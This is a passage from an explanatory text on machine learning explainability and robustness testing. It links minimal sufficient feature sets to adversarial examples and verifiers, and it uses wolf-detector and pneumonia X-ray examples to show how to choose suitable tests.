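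If a group of fixed features contains none of the features in some flipping set, all the features in that set are free to change and could alter the answer, so the group is not sufficient. If the group contains at least one feature from every flipping set, the remaining free features do not include a complete flipping set, so they cannot alter the answer.

The example also shows that testing one feature at a time can miss a feature the program uses. Replacing the snow with grass does not change the answer, because the ears are enough, but the program will call any long-snouted animal in snow a wolf, whatever its ears look like. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set. To show that a program never uses snow for this picture, the tester has to rule snow out of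 every set in either column, which means changing features in combination.

An earlier theorem, from *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), covers all inputs at once. It relates rules that guarantee an answer for every matching input, such as "long snout and pointed ears" for "wolf", to conditions that guarantee a different answer, such as "no long snout". Every rule contradicts every such condition on at least one feature, because otherwise a single input could satisfy both and the program would have to give it two answers. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) uses a related result to build rules from counterfactuals. For example, a rule that guarantees the rejection of a loan must be false for every application that would succeed.

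*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) connects these sets to norms. A group of k features that can change the answer corresponds to an adversarial example at ℓ0 distance k. In the wolf example, changing the snout alone can change the answer, so the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1.

With other norms, the tester can limit how far the free features may move. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that the same link between the two columns holds within any such limit. If no adversarial example exists within the limit, the answer is guaranteed without fixing any feature, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. For the snow detector, the set is empty when the measurements can move by 0.1 and contains only snow when they can take any value. A proof of robustness within a limit therefore cannot identify which feature matters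 when the inputs change by more than that.

The link also makes verifiers useful for explaining a network's answers. A tester starts with every feature fixed, frees one at a time, and uses a verifier to check whether the freed features could now change the answer. If so, the tester fixes the latest feature again. After one pass, the features still fixed form a minimal sufficient set. This takes 784 verifier runs for an MNIST digit, so the method suits small networks best. The guarantee also covers combinations of values that never occur in real data, so the set may include features that make no difference in practice.

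### Choosing a test

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can someone fool the system with small changes? | Worst-case search within a budget, or a proof |
| Will it cope with camera noise or rain? | Accuracy under corruptions, or on real photographs of those conditions |
| Will it work in places that look different from the training pictures? | Swapped backgrounds, and other features changed one at a time and together |
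| Does a hint in the prompt sway its answers? | The same questions with and without the hint, several times each |
| Does it notice a change that should alter the answer? | Altered inputs that people have relabelled |
| Why did it reject this application? | A counterfactual in terms the applicant understands, or a minimal sufficient set |
| Which features deserve a closer look? | Attribution methods, followed by a direct test of each suspect |

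Some systems need both kinds of test. Suppose a hospital wants to use a network that detects pneumonia from X-rays, and most of the sick patients in the training data came from one ward, whose machine prints a bold letter in the corner of every image. A network that relies on the letter could have high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on images from the same hospital, because changes of a few brightness steps cannot hide the letter. Covering the letter, or copying it onto healthy patients' images, would reveal this reliance. Only a robustness test would show whether a network that passes also keeps its diagnosis when a different machine adds faint noise or someone alters an image to support a false insurance claim.

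It makes sense to run the reliance test first, because if the network depends on the letter, the developer has to retrain it on changed data, and the old network's robustness scores no longer apply. The developer should repeat the reliance test after any adversarial training, because a bold letter survives an attack better than the faint shadow of an infected lung, and the network may have learned to rely on the letter instead.
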